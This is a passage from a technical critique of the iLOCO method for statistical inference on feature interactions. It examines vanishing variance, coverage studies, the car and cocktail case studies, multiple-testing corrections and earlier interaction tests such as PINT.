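If an ensemble predicts almost as well as possible, the bias disappears, but a new problem arises because $\sigma$ can shrink to zero. Suppose feature $j$ is useless, the features are independent, and each model predicts as well as its features allow. Leaving out $j$ then changes no prediction, whether or not the model has $k$. The four errors cancel on every row, so each row's score is exactly zero and so is $\sigma$, even if $k$ is useful. In the iLOCO simulations, 35 of the 45 pairs include a useless feature.

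The conditions on $n$ and $K$ both depend on $\sigma$. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the permitted minipatch size shrinks to zero and the required number of minipatches grows without limit. The coverage theorem therefore does not apply to the pairs an analyst wants to rule out. Gan and colleagues note that earlier methods had a milder form of this problem, which mainly affected their false-positive rates.

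Data splitting is less vulnerable because real models trained on half of the data always differ slightly. This makes $\sigma$ small but positive, so the theorem holds for those four models if the third-moment condition is met.

Other researchers have dealt with vanishing variance by adding artificial noise to each row's score or by splitting the data again. Gan and colleagues instead widen the interval to

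$$\bar h \pm z\left(\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt N} + \varepsilon_N\right), \qquad \varepsilon_N \ge c\,\lambda D\,\frac{n}{N}\log N,$$

where $c$ is a constant. Coverage then no longer depends on $\sigma$, but the extra width can be enormous. For 500 rows with 100 in each minipatch, it is $1.2\,c\lambda D$, compared with a standard error of 0.01 in the example of two useless features. With 22 rows per minipatch, it is $0.27\,c\lambda D$. $D$ is also unknown, so Gan and colleagues estimate it from the data with a heuristic. The iLOCO algorithms in the preprint use the original interval without this extra term.

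### The coverage study

Little and colleagues tested 90% confidence intervals on the regression data with one pairwise interaction, using a kernel method, a neural network and a random forest. They repeated the experiment 50 times and counted how often the interval for a pair without an interaction contained its target, which they approximated with 10,000 new rows and 10,000 random minipatches. The iLOCO-MP intervals contained the target slightly more than 90% of the time, and the iLOCO-Split intervals reached 90% once the sample was large enough. A second study, in which the tested pair had an interaction of strength 2, gave similar results.

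Fifty repetitions are too few to measure coverage precisely. If the true coverage is 90%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and there is about an 11% chance that at least 48 of the 50 intervals cover the target. The study is still useful for iLOCO-MP, because it used minipatches that violate the theorem's conditions and found no sign of undercoverage.

However, the study compared the intervals with the score of the fitted models, not with zero. It doesn't report how often the interval excluded zero for pairs of features that don't interact, which is the false-positive rate of the test that users will want to run.

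### Cars and cocktails

The first case study predicts how acceptable a car is from the Car Evaluation data, which has 1,728 rows and 15 binary columns. Little and colleagues trained 10,000 decision trees, each on 20% of the rows and 20% of the columns, and computed 90% intervals for all 105 pairs of columns. The most important pairs included "medium price" with "low maintenance", and "4 doors" with "5+ doors".

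The second of these cannot be an interaction. No car has both four doors and five or more, so the two indicators are never both 1. A constant plus a separate effect for each indicator can reproduce any values for the three remaining combinations, so every function of these two columns is additive on the data.

Correlation can explain the positive score. The doors variable has four equally common categories, and the 15 columns suggest that the researchers dropped one category of each variable as a baseline. Any two door indicators then have a correlation of −1/3, and negative correlation can raise the score of an additive pair, as calculated earlier.

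For example, suppose the outcome is higher by $b$ for cars with four or more doors, and two doors is the baseline. Without the "4 doors" column, a model cannot distinguish four-door cars from two-door ones, which increases squared error by $b^2/8$. Leaving out "5+ doors" has the same effect. Without both columns, the model cannot distinguish the three categories, and squared error increases by $b^2/6$. The score is $b^2/8 + b^2/8 - b^2/6 = b^2/12$, which is positive even though there is no interaction.

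"4 people" and "low safety" also had a high score, but the lower end of the interval was below zero. Little and colleagues conclude that the pair doesn't affect all cars consistently. The two features do interact, though, because every car with low safety in this dataset is unacceptable, so room for four people can only help if safety is better. The interval is probably wide because both features have strong separate effects, as with the house prices.

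It is also hard to say what population the intervals describe. The 1,728 rows list every possible combination of the six original variables once, so they are not a random sample of cars.

The second dataset contains 15,972 cocktail recipes from the website *Difford's Guide*, with indicators for the 200 most common ingredients and the site's rating as the target. The ensemble consisted of the 30,000 kernel regressors mentioned in the previous section. Little and colleagues show intervals for 40 pairs. They highlight triple sec with agave syrup, which often appear together in margaritas, and coffee liqueur with espresso, the basis of espresso martinis. The pair of cranberry juice and black raspberry liqueur has a fairly high score but a wide interval.

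These results are more plausible than the result for doors. Ingredients that often appear together are positively correlated. If both raise the rating, correlation alone would lower their score, so a positive score is better evidence of an interaction.

However, the theorem's conditions are far from satisfied here. Each minipatch has 7,986 rows, while $\sqrt N$ is 126. $N\log N$ is about 155,000, so 30,000 minipatches would be too few unless $\lambda D$ is less than half of $\sigma$. $D$ will usually be much larger than $\sigma$, because it is the largest possible difference between two models' predictions. The normal approximation may also be poor for rare pairs, despite the large dataset. If two ingredients appear together in only 16 recipes, their interaction affects only 16 rows.

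### Testing many pairs at once

With 200 ingredients there are 19,900 pairs. If every pair had a true score of zero and every 90% interval had exact coverage, about 995 intervals would lie entirely above zero by chance.

Little and colleagues say their intervals control the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss their targets. Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli introduced this rate in 2005 for cases where analysts choose which intervals to report after seeing the data. Unadjusted intervals control it if the analyst reports all of them, as in the car study. If the analyst selects $R$ of $Q$ intervals based on the data, the adjusted method requires a confidence level of $1 - R\alpha/Q$.

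If the researchers chose the 40 cocktail pairs for their high scores, the confidence level should be $1 - 40 \times 0.1/19{,}900$, or 99.98%, which would make the intervals 2.3 times as wide. If they chose the pairs without looking at the scores, the level needs no adjustment.

Controlling the false coverage rate also doesn't limit the share of false positives among the pairs called significant. Even if the 105 car intervals have the right coverage overall, about five could lie above zero by chance when every true score is zero.

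The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. It works however the scores depend on each other. For 19,900 pairs it replaces 1.645 standard errors with about 4.6, making the intervals 2.8 times as wide. But thresholds this extreme are reliable only if the normal approximation is very accurate. In the worst case, the approximation's error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.008 for the cocktail data, while the corrected test allows a probability of 0.0000025 in each tail.

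Less strict methods control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported results. The most common ones make assumptions about how the test statistics depend on each other. Liu and Zheng call controlling this rate "highly non-trivial" for single-feature LOCO because that dependence is unknown. It is even harder for pair scores, because all pairs that contain a given feature share that feature's leave-out error.

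Testing fewer pairs is usually better than correcting for thousands. The screening step from the previous section can reduce 20 features to six, which leaves 15 pairs and a Bonferroni threshold of 2.7 standard errors. The screening and the intervals must then use different held-out rows, because otherwise the selection will bias the scores. This leaves less data for each step. In a simulation by Liu and Zheng with 200 rows and 500 features, LOCO scores from data splitting barely separated half of the useful features from the useless ones, while minipatch scores separated them better.

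### Other tests for interactions

Welchowski and Edelmann (2024), in *Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models*, use partial dependence instead of left-out errors. They compare the variance of the model's output with the variance of a version without interactions. For a chosen set of features $s$, the version without interactions is the partial dependence on all the other features, plus the separate partial dependence on each feature in $s$. The test statistic is based on

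$$\text{IAD}_s = \operatorname{Var}\big(F(X)\big) - \operatorname{Var}\Big(F_{\setminus s}(X_{\setminus s}) + \sum_{j \in s} F_j(X_j)\Big).$$

For the house prices with an interaction, the variances are 8,750 and 8,125. They differ by 625, the variance of the interaction term. Welchowski and Edelmann make this comparison with an ordinary Z-test on held-out data.

The test works with any model and requires no refitting or resampling, so it takes much less computation than Friedman and Popescu's bootstrap. In its simplest form, it averages the difference between the two versions' squared deviations over the rows. For the house prices, these differences have a standard deviation of about 4,500, so about 140 rows would give a 50% chance of detecting the interaction at the 10% level, compared with 390 for iLOCO.

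Unlike iLOCO, the test checks whether the features in $s$ interact with anything in the fitted model, so a significant result for size and location together doesn't mean that they interact with each other. The test would also detect a spurious interaction that the model has learned, because it doesn't compare predictions with outcomes. If the features are correlated, the interaction term may be correlated with the rest of the model, in which case the difference in variances no longer measures the interaction alone. An exactly additive model also has the vanishing-variance problem, because the two versions give the same value on every row.

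The PINT procedure of Herbinger and colleagues, which compares interaction strengths with those from shuffled outcomes, also examines whether a feature interacts with anything and doesn't identify pairs. Herbinger and colleagues prove that its false-positive rate is at most $\alpha + \epsilon$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level,

$$\epsilon = \max_{t > 0}\big[P(R_j > t) - P(R_j^{\text{shuffled}} > t)\big]$$

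and $R_j$ is the estimated interaction strength of a feature that doesn't really interact. The 5% limit given earlier for PINT holds when $\epsilon$ is zero. It can be positive when features are strongly correlated and the spurious interaction is easier to learn than the true effect. They also prove that PINT detects a real interaction with near certainty in large samples, provided the algorithm learns a constant from shuffled outcomes and captures at least part of the interaction from the real ones.

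PINT was tested on the target $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2x_1x_2$, where $x_3$ was almost a copy of $x_2$ and a fourth feature was irrelevant. In 30 repetitions with 300 or 500 rows, PINT flagged $x_1$ and $x_2$ and ignored the other two features, apart from a few errors when it used accumulated local effects. H-statistics were above zero for all four features, including the irrelevant one, so an analyst would have to choose a threshold. iLOCO would have trouble with these data because a model without $x_2$ can use $x_3$ instead.

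PINT used 100 shuffles in this test, so its smallest possible p-value was 1/101. That is too large to be significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction for 20 features. A significant result would require at least 399 shuffles, with a model refit for each.

Both methods appeared before iLOCO. Friedman and Popescu's bootstrap dates from 2008, and Welchowski and Edelmann published their test in June 2024. Herbinger and colleagues also list a formal test for two-way interactions by Wei-Yin Loh from 2002 and a 2017 test of additivity for tree-based models by Mentch and Hooker. The claim in Little and colleagues' 2025 preprint that iLOCO is the first method for statistical inference on feature interactions is therefore wrong as stated.

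The earlier methods test whether an interaction exists or whether a model contains one. iLOCO gives a confidence interval for how much an interaction changes prediction error, and it works with any learning algorithm. It may well be the first method to do both. The journal version's title calls this inference "distribution-free", which is accurate only in the sense that the method assumes no particular distribution. The guarantee holds in the limit of large samples and requires a bounded third moment, which some distributions don't have.
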